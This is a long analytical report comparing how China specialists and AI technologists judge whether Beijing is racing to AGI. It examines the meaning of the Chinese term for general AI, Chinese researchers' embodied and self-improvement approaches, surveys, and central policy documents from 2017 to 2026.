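# How China specialists and AI technologists judge China's AI intentions

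## The question, the two kinds of expert and the terms they use

China and the United States are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and observers disagree about what China's leaders want from the technology. Many American technologists say China is racing the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Many specialists on China say its leaders mainly want AI used across the economy and kept under the Communist Party's control. The disagreement matters for policy because a common American argument against slowing AI development depends on a judgment about China.

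The American journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, set out that argument in four steps. America must slow down before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control. But it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Thompson writes that he has lost count of the very bright people around the AI industry who told him "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defended American AI strategy by pointing to China. He gives no names or numbers, so this is a reporter's impression.

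On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), highlighted his condition that democratic countries should slow down only so far as American companies keep their lead over China. According to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said three days later that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Amodei and Johnson wanted different things, but both relied on an expectation about China.

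"China won't slow down" is a weaker claim than "China is racing to AGI", and it could be true even if China isn't racing. Channing Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) reports that neither government agreed to slow anything down when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. Yet Lee finds that the main tension in Chinese policy is between the Party's control over information and the speed at which the economy adopts AI. A government with those priorities might refuse a slowdown for reasons unrelated to reaching AGI first. Belief in a race matters at the second step of the argument, the claim that America can't slow down alone. If China isn't heading for AGI, America would give up much less by pausing, unless Chinese labs following close behind would reach AGI anyway.

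### AGI, superintelligence and racing

AGI has no agreed definition, and who counts as pursuing it depends partly on how demanding a definition is used. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown University, told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that people loosely take AGI to mean the ability to learn any intellectual task a human can. Their research centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has elsewhere described it as a hypothetical state in which AI exceeds human cognitive skills in all domains. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has spoken of AI that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities, a standard a company could meet while falling well short of CSET's. The Chinese policy term usually translated as AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean "general-purpose AI".

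Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving their successors with little or no human work. Many American technologists expect it to take AI from roughly human level to superintelligence quickly, while Chinese scientists tend to expect something slower. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that the Chinese scientists' thinking converges on human-level intelligence that needs contact with the physical world, for instance through robots. Two people who both say they are working towards AGI can therefore have quite different machines in mind.

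Racing means giving priority to reaching AGI before a rival and making real sacrifices in other aims to do so. Those sacrifices distinguish racing from simply wanting to do well in AI, which nearly every government with an AI budget does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission among the American advocates of racing. In 2024 the commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, looks at whether China has made such sacrifices. Chan argues that a government racing to AGI would have hurried to import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get. Beijing let in some and held back others to protect China's own chip industry, which suggests that it did not put AGI above all its other aims.

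### Intention, capability and three separate questions

How good Chinese AI is and what China means to do with it are different matters. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, puts Chinese models about half a year behind the most advanced American ones, but concedes that nobody has a firm way to measure the gap. Even a reliable measurement wouldn't show whether China wants to be first, because a country can badly want to be first and still be behind, or take the lead while pursuing another goal.

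The two are hard to keep apart in practice. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to AGI?* (2025), a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" from a newsletter on Chinese technology, set out to deal only with intention. When the Skeptic observed that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, the Believer answered that American export controls had kept the chips away. The Skeptic replied that China had added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but had spread them across small and often underused sites. The Skeptic concluded that China lacked belief in AGI, and so used a fact about hardware as evidence of intention. The inference is weaker than it looks, because chips with many owners stay scattered unless somebody buys them up or commandeers them. A dozen companies that each wanted AGI but could not afford a giant cluster would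 produce the same pattern.

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had won the debate, at least on government policy, but concluded that the question wrongly treated China as a single actor. The question contains at least three separate questions.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that AI is "far and away" the technology China's top leaders care about most, and that they see it as an enabler for a huge range of industries. In America, by contrast, people interpret each new development as a sign of how close AGI is. Leaders can therefore care enormously about AI without caring much about AGI, but people often cite evidence that they care about AI as evidence that they care about AGI.

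Leaders of Chinese AI labs often talk about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was its goal, and Chan quotes or cites the heads of four other companies saying similar things. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry more focused on efficiency and adoption, so specialists disagree even about how common the ambition is. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. The labs also may not know what the state intends. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, notes that lab leaders reported no government pressure to stop releasing their models openly, while according to press reports Beijing was considering export restrictions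 on the most advanced ones.

The most important question for the argument about slowing down may be what Beijing would do if it came to believe AGI was near, because a slowdown would have to last for years and leaders can change their minds. At a 2025 Washington event described by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025), Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University said that if he were Xi and heard what the American labs were promising, he would find even a tenuous American lead nearly intolerable. One plausible reason AI had not destabilised US-China relations more is that Xi did not believe the labs. If so, his calm is evidence of what he believed in 2025, but very little evidence of how he would act if his beliefs changed.

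*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may feel compelled to start racing if the race narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Qian expects that if China did decide to race, it would not rush to build the software superintelligence that American labs have in mind. Belief in superintelligence might also cause alarm. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", though, as jacquesthibs points out, it did not call for slowing down.

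### Who makes AI policy in China

"Beijing" is shorthand for a large and partly hidden system. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, places real power in the Communist Party. The Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee lead the Party, and commissions beneath them oversee fields such as cyberspace and science. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the major development plans, including the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the 2025 plan for AI+. AI+ is the national programme for applying AI across industry, science, public services and government. Ministries and agencies write almost all the regulations. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI models and oversees their testing, while the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, leads on AI+. City and provincial governments run their own programmes,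 sometimes years ahead of the central government, and private companies build most of the best-known models.

The state has ways to influence those companies. For example, a fund under the Cyberspace Administration owns small "golden shares" in ByteDance and Weibo, according to Asia Society. But companies also influence the state. afraw's *Topology of "China AI"* cites an interview with an engineer at a large Chinese technology company, identified as H, who said that stakeholders negotiate policy and the government supplies the compromise.

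Outsiders usually cannot know enough to say that "Beijing has decided" something. Sheehan calls parts of his map informed speculation. After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders apparently gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries, but they never announced the role, and Sheehan could not confirm how it works. Lee sorts the agencies into a "control" camp and a "speed" camp but adds that they overlap.

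### China specialists and technologists

A China specialist's authority rests on knowledge of Chinese language, politics, history or institutions. Hannas, for example, used to oversee the CIA's use of open sources on Chinese science and technology, as The Washington Times (2025) reports, and his Georgetown team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents. These specialists work from speeches, plans, regulations, state media and conversations in China, and much of their evidence comes from wording, rank and sequence. Sheehan notes that the NDRC has appeared as the second signatory on key AI regulations since mid-2023, a small sign of its new influence. ChinaTalk's Skeptic played down a meeting between Xi and DeepSeek's founder partly because the best seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD. Other specialists study the laboratories' own research. A 2023 CSET paper examined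 Chinese research on modelling human cognition, whereas earlier studies had relied on scientists' public statements about pursuing general AI.

Technologists' authority comes from building, studying or forecasting AI systems. They draw on test results, training methods, talk inside the labs, and figures on compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). They trust trends they can measure. Chan describes American technology leaders as strong believers in "scaling laws", here meaning the idea that adding compute to present designs will lead to AGI. Those who accept this trend then tend to ask what any sensible government would do on seeing it, and to infer the government's motive from the size of the stakes.

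Some evidence takes both kinds of expert to find and interpret. China's industry ministry listed "AGI" as a focus of one funding round, which on its face supports the Believer. But the projects aimed at data centres with only 1,024 advanced chips each. It takes a China specialist to find the funding call and someone with an engineer's sense of scale to see that 1,024 chips is tiny compared with an American cluster.

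### Three readings, and the people who don't fit

The applications-first reading is that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy and does not prioritize AGI. Chan, who holds this view, says that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and that nobody "won" the internet.

The dual-track reading is that Beijing is pursuing AGI and the wide application of AI at the same time. Matthew Johnson argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, 2025) that applications bring the Party growth and legitimacy, while frontier research gives it a path to AGI under its own control.

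In the racing reading, Beijing's top priority is to reach AGI before the United States does. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the technology executive Alexandr Wang telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", on the premise that the two countries are already in a race.

The dual-track and racing readings are easy to confuse. They again differ in the cost. China could conceivably follow two tracks and reach AGI first without having raced.

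A person's profession doesn't reliably predict which reading they hold. Hannas and Chang, both China specialists, told Kuo that both countries are "talking the same endgame". Johnson cites the AI+ plan as proof that AGI has become a national goal, while Chan notes that the plan never directly mentions AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics described himself to Thompson as "an outlier" for thinking that Chinese firms are more serious about AGI and self-improvement than most people believe.

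Technologists also disagree among themselves. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has criticised American companies for their narrow focus on AGI and praised China for applying AI throughout society. CSET objected that Schmidt had overlooked China's state-sponsored pursuit of AGI, so in that exchange it was the China researchers who stressed AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of advanced AI at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI strategy, wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that China did not appear to be racing. Thompson recalls that several AI experts long insisted on much the same thing, and thinks they have since become less certain.

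Some people belong to both groups. H, the engineer, studied in California, leads an open-source AI project in China and debates on LessWrong. His account is mainly relevant to what Chinese labs want and how they deal with officials.

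## What "general AI" means in Chinese policy and research

Much of the argument over whether Beijing wants AGI is about the meaning of a six-character term, 通用人工智能. *Tongyong* (通用) is an ordinary adjective meaning "in general use" or "fit for many uses", *rengong* (人工) means "artificial", and *zhineng* (智能) means "intelligence". In the English phrase "artificial general intelligence", "general" describes the intelligence, which suggests a comparison with the human mind. *Tongyong* instead describes "artificial intelligence" as a whole, so the Chinese term contrasts more naturally with AI built for a single job.

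Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, considered this word order important. They argued that the Chinese, by putting "general" first, had dropped the assumption that a machine must imitate human intelligence, "possibly without thinking about it". They examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that writers used the term for more broadly capable AI, which might be below, at or above human level.

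Hannas and Chang later told Kuo nearly the opposite. After studying thousands of documents, their team had found that Chinese writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. The term's history supports them. Pei Wang, a colleague of the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, proposed it for the same concept that Goertzel was popularising in English. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order but had feared people would misconstrue the abbreviation "GAI".

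The bracketed "AGI" is weaker evidence than the history, because a writer who adds it treats the two labels as equivalent but may mean something modest by both. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examines "Way to AGI", a Chinese community site with more than two million visitors, where people learn to register for ChatGPT, build simple chatbots and make money from them. Only two of its hundreds of documents discuss AGI as a concept, and one person wrote both. In an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), complains that most company people who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the word to raise funds and attract attention.

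### One title, three translations

In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures whose title contains the disputed term. On its English page, the government describes their purpose as growing the city's "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" sector. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+"* (2024) cites the same measures, and CSET's translation of the plan uses "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence". Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, uses a third version, "General Artificial Intelligence".

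The city's English page gives the impression that Beijing was already funding human-level AI in 2023, while CSET's translation suggests versatile software. The Chinese text can be read either way, and the city's choice of English doesn't show which meaning was intended, since its translators may simply have used the familiar term.

CSET gives its reason in a translator's note to *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025), a Chinese financial news outlet's interview with Zhu. The translator explains that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable form of AI, whereas "AGI" implies one that resembles human cognition. That may be true in general, but it fits this interview badly. Zhu wants AI that aligns with human logical thinking, and he based his test for it on the tests used to track infants' development. He wants general AI to handle unlimited tasks, notice for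 itself what needs doing, and make decisions based on its own values.

The neighbouring Chinese terms are easier to pin down.

| Chinese term | Literal meaning | What writers usually mean |
|---|---|---|
| 专用人工智能 | special-purpose AI | AI for one kind of task |
| 通用大模型 | general large model | a large model not tied to one industry |
| 通用人工智能 | general AI | broadly capable AI, or human-level AI |
| 强人工智能 | strong AI | human-level AI, sometimes including anything beyond it |
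| 超级智能, 超级人工智能 | superintelligence | AI that surpasses people in every respect |

Chinese writers can therefore use "strong AI" to refer clearly to human-level AI. Hannas and colleagues cite two military academics who used the term in a 2018 article calling for research on the use of strong AI in weapons. An analyst who searched only for 通用人工智能 could miss that article and would find a lot of material about chatbots.

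### Deciding the sense in a given text

The best evidence of what a text means by "general AI" is its own definition, if it has one. Heide's 2023 post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, quotes one from the state-run Economic Daily: "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition is demanding, but it doesn't mention humans. The newspaper used it to explain a Politburo statement from April 2023, so it is about as close to an official definition as usage that year gets.

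A definition published in January 2026 does compare general AI with human intelligence. In People's Daily's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is paying attention to super AI"), a commentator at the Party's main newspaper talked to Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The commentator opened by contrasting enthusiasm for general AI with the way people talk about superintelligence. In the English excerpts, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng calls general AI an "information processing tool that approaches or reaches the level of human intelligence". Zeng describes superintelligence as a life-like entity that would develop its own consciousness and be harder to control.

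Zeng was speaking as a scientist, and China Daily attached a disclaimer. His view still matters for reading policy, because an official who shared it could favour human-level AI as a useful tool but fear what might come after it. Technologists who expect one to lead quickly to the other are likely to treat support for the first as support for both. Chinese writers disagree about where the break comes. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, a philosophical article on whether AI develops continuously, Yang (2025) argues that the ladder popularly pictured as running from narrow AI through general intelligence to superintelligence has gaps, one of them where AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent.

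When a document doesn't define "general", a contrasting term may help. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models" with "industry-specific large models". "General" is contrasted with "industry-specific" here, so it means general-purpose. Johnson counts the meeting as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, but the wording doesn't support that. The five-year plan of March 2026, however, mentions general AI separately from general large models, as Qian observes in the ChinaTalk essay on self-improvement. Qian thinks "general-purpose AI" was a safe translation in 2017 but no longer is. The separate mention does suggest that the planners had in mind something beyond today's models, but it doesn't show how far beyond.

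The third check is what the money is for. Beijing's 2023 measures apply "AGI technologies" to enquiries at government offices and customer support in finance, neither of which needs anything close to a human-level machine. One item, however, supports research on brain-inspired and embodied systems. The measures also refer to "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems", which makes existing large models one kind of general AI. A single document can thus use the term for both products on sale and a distant research goal, and "AGI" is a poor translation for the first. If none of the three checks settles the meaning, it is safest to write "general AI" and not to count the text as evidence for either side.

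### What Chinese researchers expect general AI to be

Leading Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach general AI, but many doubt that language models alone will be enough. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects their statements. Huang Tiejun, a former director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three routes: large models trained on masses of data; embodied AI, meaning robots and similar systems that learn by acting in the physical world and observing the results; and brain-inspired AI, which imitates the structure or workings of the brain. He expects general AI to need all three.

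Tang Jie, the founder of the model company Zhipu (now Z.ai), thinks scaling up models still has a long way to go but that human-level AI must also be "embodied in the world". Zeng is building his system from spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons exchange brief pulses as brain cells do. Zhu thinks large language models are a dead end. He likens China's achievements in building them to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. His alternative is Tong Tong, a child in a simulated world who began in a small room with some toys, moved to a three-bedroom apartment with a family, and now solves problems in a town.

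Zhu and Zeng run laboratories that depend on the approaches they recommend, so they have reasons to talk down language models. The statements also date from 2024 or earlier. Language models have since become much better at mathematics and reasoning, so some of these scientists may think differently now.

Qian finds that many of the proposals share a design, which Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, describes as a closed loop. A "brain" handles language, images and other inputs, and includes a world model, which predicts how the system's surroundings will change when it acts. A robot body then acts in the world, and the model learns from the results and modifies itself. Wu, the head of Alibaba, says such a loop is desirable because a fixed store of data, however large, contains only what people have already expressed.

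The veteran AI scientist Zhang Bo arranges the same ideas in three stages: language models interact with people, then AI agents interact with virtual worlds, and finally embodied AI interacts with the physical world. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026), a paper by researchers at Tsinghua University, goes furthest, proposing a system that would update its own memory, choose or invent its own tasks, revise its own model and even alter its body. Much of this is still a proposal, since several of the existing systems the paper reviews work only in software, such as one that learns to use websites.

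Chinese labs and researchers disagree on the details. According to Qian, DeepSeek shows no clear interest in embodied AI, Z.ai treats coding agents as central, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao expects large models to remain the foundation of everything else. Unlike American labs, they rarely present automated coding as the key to AGI. A feedback loop that runs through the physical world also takes far longer to complete than one that runs through code.

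Qian suggests that a shortage of chips helped to form this outlook. China is badly placed if AGI depends on automating AI research with enormous amounts of compute, but well placed if it depends on robots, factories and data from the physical world, in which case China also has time to improve its chips. Qian thinks the chip shortage, official enthusiasm for deployment and real belief in this outlook probably developed together. This is plausible but hard to test, because researchers who believed in embodiment for purely scientific reasons would say much the same.

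Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Scientists who want AGI describe their work in the language of AI+, and Qian says their ideas have been reaching China's leaders. Zheng Nanning, a professor who defines AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Qian also notes that the new five-year plan echoes phrases scientists had been using about AGI, including "swarm intelligence".

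The briefing is better evidence than the similar wording, because planners could have taken the phrase from a decade of their own documents without drawing on anyone's theory of AGI. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) had already listed crowd intelligence, a common rendering of the same idea, among the directions for Chinese AI.

### Self-improvement under other names

If Chinese researchers expect AGI to come through robots, they may do work that Americans would associate with AGI but call it something else. Qian gives two examples. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records directly back into training. It also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither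 organization used the Chinese phrase for recursive self-improvement. The institute presented its research in terms of "agentic" ability and the state's AI+ targets.

Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automating programming is profitable whatever a company believes about AGI. Analysts can therefore infer little from the absence of a term. Keyword lists can also mistranslate terms or include irrelevant ones. The list in Hannas and colleagues' 2022 report, which they called a first attempt, translates "intelligence explosion" as 知识爆炸, "knowledge explosion". It also includes the relative strength index, a stock-trading indicator that shares the abbreviation RSI with recursive self-improvement.

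Qian needs more support for the further claim that most technical readers would say both organisations were attempting recursive self-improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen (2026) distinguishes bounded self-refinement, where a system improves within limits that people set, from research loops that run autonomously. The share of code that AI writes doesn't show who decides what to build or which experiments to run. Chen also finds that very few researchers work on measuring self-improvement well enough for governance, so outsiders have no good way to assess either example.

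The label can also mislead in the other direction. *Empowering Real-World* (2025) is a practical survey of AI agents for industry, yet its five-level scale ends with agents that would govern themselves and evolve along with human society. A "Level 5" agent might, for instance, run a company, set its strategy and invent its business models. The survey acknowledges that no such system exists. It is easy to add a visionary last level to a scale, so papers of this kind are poor evidence that somebody is trying to build such a system.

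### What surveys add

Statements by famous scientists may not represent the field. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a Chinese survey with 1,032 valid responses. More than 76% of the AI scholars and developers thought strong AI was achievable. Among all respondents, 77% thought people should develop it and 68% thought it would pose an existential risk, so many evidently believed both. The date respondents chose most often for strong AI was 2050. Of a small group with academic honours, about 5% expected autonomous AI to reach human level before 2030.

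These numbers need careful interpretation because Zeng and Sun collected the answers in mid-2021, before ChatGPT, partly by sharing the questionnaire on WeChat, and under a third of respondents worked in AI. The survey also defined strong AI to include both AGI and superintelligence, so the results can't show whether respondents welcomed human-level AI as a tool but feared superintelligence, the distinction Zeng drew five years later.

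Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, have more recent figures, but for students. In April 2024 they questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities and found that 80% expected AI to do society more good than harm. Many future Chinese researchers will come from those two universities. But people can be optimistic about AI in general without wanting to build AGI, and neither survey measures what the government wants.

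### Does China back several routes at once?

Hannas and Chang mainly argue that China is pursuing general AI by several routes, and that observers who watch only language models miss part of the effort. In their reply to Schmidt for CSET, they list brain-inspired AI, embodied AI, hybrids that connect brains to computers, and large models like DeepSeek's. The 2025 paper supports this with the scientists' doubts about language models, a review of research papers and official calls for alternatives. In March 2024, for example, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences urged China to explore general AI "in multiple ways". American companies, by contrast, have bet heavily on language models and might have few alternatives if those models don't lead to general AI.

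The review of papers can't show that Chinese research is more diverse than American research, because the team did not search American papers in the same way. The team looked for work that mentioned both general AI and language models, found 78 papers and discarded 15 as off topic. From the remaining 63 they chose 24 as examples of Chinese research on the problems that keep language models from becoming general. Some of these follow another route, including Zeng's work on spiking networks, but others try to improve language models, such as a paper on fine-tuning them more efficiently. American organisations are also exploring alternatives, such as the world models Qian mentions at Google DeepMind and World Labs.

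Funding is a poor guide to national aims because most of these routes have other uses. Qian thinks the state probably supports embodied AI because the workforce is shrinking. In a 2016 speech Xi praised connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, for what it could do for brain disease as well as for intelligent technology. A government with no interest in AGI could have funded both fields. Also, one of the plans Hannas and colleagues cite for embodied AI comes from Haidian, a district of Beijing, and a district's industrial policy can't be treated as a national goal.

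BIGAI is harder to explain without an interest in general AI. Johnson reports that it opened in 2020 with the support of the city and two national ministries, and that its task is to build general agents with core human cognitive abilities. They probably wouldn't pay for that unless they wanted at least a chance of general AI. But this is far from showing that general AI is a priority. To judge that, we would need to know how much funding such institutes receive compared with programmes for applying AI, and whether they keep it when the two compete.

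The definition of general AI has also changed. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues thought it didn't matter whether Chinese research led to human-level AI, because broadly capable systems would be just as important. By that standard nearly any ambitious AI laboratory is pursuing general AI, and the claim that China is doing so is almost impossible to refute. By 2025 they were defining general AI as matching or exceeding most human cognitive skills. Evidence that meets the first definition may not meet the second, so it can't by itself support their remark to Kuo that both countries want the same thing.

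Their advice to watch more than language models still holds despite these objections, because a robot-learning programme that officials funded to help factories could produce something far more general than they planned.

Applied AI and AGI are hardest to separate in Wuhan. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* reports that developers there hope that data from the whole range of human activity in a city will help AGI emerge, and that the improved systems will then go back into use and learn more. If they are right, spending on applied AI is also spending on AGI, so a large budget for applications is not evidence against an interest in AGI. But a city official who approves better traffic control or hospital software may not share the developers' hope.

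## Central policy documents from 2017 to 2026

The term 通用人工智能 can refer to a versatile chatbot or to a human-level machine, so its use in a government document is weak evidence of China's intentions. China specialists also look at who issued the document, how it differs from the previous one, and what officials did afterwards. Six central texts from July 2017 to March 2026 supply much of the evidence that China specialists and AI technologists cite in their disagreement, and some of the quotations read differently in context.

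### How specialists read a document

Five-year plans rank near the top of China's policy documents. The Party's Central Committee issues recommendations, the government compiles a plan from them, and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopts it. The State Council publishes its own major policies in the numbered "Guo Fa" series, which Xiong describes in *The AI Mandate*. In that series, the AI plan was No. 35 of 2017 and the AI+ opinions were No. 11 of 2025. The two have equal rank, so rank doesn't explain the differences between them.

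A Politburo "collective study session" is less formal. An outside expert leads a discussion on one topic, and the choice of topic can signal what the leadership considers important, according to *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), a translation from the Washington think tank CSIS. Xi gives a speech, which ministries then study, but the session produces no programme with deadlines.

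The version one reads also matters. NPC Observer (2026), a website that follows the legislature, hosts the draft of the latest Five-Year Plan. The first page carries a notice that the final text published by Xinhua prevails.

The next step is to compare the new text with the previous one. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists, gives several examples. Ben Murphy of CSET notes that commercial spaceflight had one passing mention in the plan for 2021–25 and is now among ten "new industries" to develop. Extra emphasis can also mean that earlier policy has failed. The call for companies to take the lead in innovation has grown from a single mention in the older plan to a whole chapter in the new one, and Murphy concludes that the problem is getting worse.

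Specialists then give more weight to a goal in the main text than to an item in a list, and more to "accelerate breakthroughs" than to "encourage" or "explore". Translators can easily distort these differences in wording by choosing a slightly stronger word or adding an adverb.

Many of the targets are signals, as the verbs are, even though they look like firmer evidence. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats the adoption percentages in the AI+ opinions as aspirations that show officials and firms where to direct their efforts. The detailed roadmaps are in the sector and provincial plans. Budgets would be better evidence, but neither the 2017 plan nor the AI+ opinions contains one.

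Finally, official media explain what a document's new phrases mean, and ministries and local governments turn some of them into programmes. After the 2017 plan, for example, the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan with concrete metrics, which DigiChina translated as *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018). Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the 2026 forum, argues that signals matter only if someone acts on them. He points to a Finance Ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20% price advantage when government buyers compare bids.

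### The 2017 plan and Xi's 2018 speech

The New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 uses the term 通用人工智能 (general AI) once, in a box of research topics. It appears in the last of five topics under "big data intelligence theory", which covers data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI. The box has seven other headings, including brain-inspired and quantum computing.

*China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), DigiChina's translation of the plan, lists goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and general AI isn't among them. China was to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020 and make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025. By 2030 it was to become the world's primary AI innovation centre, with a core AI industry exceeding 1 trillion yuan.

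A more ambitious passage gets less attention than the box, though it is better evidence of human-level ambitions in 2017. In it, the State Council wanted "hybrid enhanced intelligence" whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. But hybrid intelligence here means people and machines working together, and it is less remarkable for a person with a machine to outperform a person than for a machine to do so alone.

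Parts of the plan also fit the dual-track reading, if that reading is about AI in general. Officials were to advance research, products and industry together, and to strengthen long-term research while promoting large-scale applications. One of the plan's four basic principles, on the role of the market, included the instruction to "remain oriented toward application".

In October 2018 Xi held a Politburo study session on AI. According to Matthew Johnson's article for the Jamestown Foundation, Xi urged scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" of the frontier and called for transformative, disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems. Johnson concedes that Xi didn't use the term AGI. The 2017 plan had already called for breakthroughs in the same four areas, using the same two adjectives. The session added Xi's personal authority, which matters because officials study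 his speeches, but it didn't change the plan's aims.

### The Politburo in 2023 and 2025

General AI was taken up at a much higher political level on April 28, 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. A Politburo meeting on the economy concluded that China must "pay attention to the development of AGI" and take risk prevention into account, in the wording of the South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. Heide counted this as a first for a Politburo readout, the official summary of a meeting.

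The readout ranked far above a box of research topics, but its line on AGI was slight. It only called for attention to the subject, in a passage on industrial policy that also covered new energy vehicles. The headline of ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* credited Xi personally, although the readout attributes its conclusions to the meeting. Most of the early follow-up was local, including the city of Beijing's measures a month later.

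The Politburo held its second study session on AI on April 25, 2025. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) notes that it was the first since 2018. The middle part of the official three-part title is 突出应用导向, which Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) translates as "prioritize practical application" and Rinehart's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) as "maintain an application-oriented approach". The Chinese verb means to make something stand out. That is weaker than "prioritize", which implies that something else comes second, but stronger than "maintain", which implies that nothing has changed. The 2017 plan had placed the same orientation within a principle about markets, so its move to the title gave it more prominence.

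In the body of the Chinese readout, however, Xi said that China must achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to seize the initiative and win an advantage in AI. He wanted the country to concentrate its efforts on advanced chips and basic software. He also wanted companies to lead a system joining research to industry, and AI to help upgrade traditional sectors.

Rinehart and Johnson drew opposite conclusions from this session, and each left out the part of the readout that weakened his case. Rinehart, who argues that China puts adoption over AGI, quotes the title and three long passages on industry, cooperation and policy support, but not the one on basic theory. Johnson quotes the passage on basic theory at length but never mentions the title's words about application. He finds "equal weight" on the two aims and, because the session came soon after DeepSeek's success, a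 "tacit endorsement" of AGI. Neither the title nor the passage on research mentions general AI. The readout shows that Xi wanted basic research as well as applications, and that whoever wrote the title chose to stress applications.

### The AI+ opinions of August 2025

Four months later the State Council published its opinions on AI+. The term 通用人工智能 does not occur in the Chinese text. Its absence probably doesn't mean that Beijing had lost interest in AGI since 2023, but it weakens the claim that this document made AGI a national goal.

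The opinions that the State Council (2025) issued to every province and ministry set targets for the use of AI. In CSET's translation, adoption of smart devices and AI agents should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. An agent here is software that carries out tasks for its user. The devices include cars, phones, computers, home appliances and wearables, so a family's purchase of a new phone could count toward the targets.

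The order of the text and the choice of coordinator also support this reading. The text lists six fields of application first and models only afterwards, as the first of eight kinds of "basic support". In 2017 the State Council put the office for carrying out the plan in the Ministry of Science and Technology, but in 2025 it gave the coordinating job to the NDRC, the economic planning agency.

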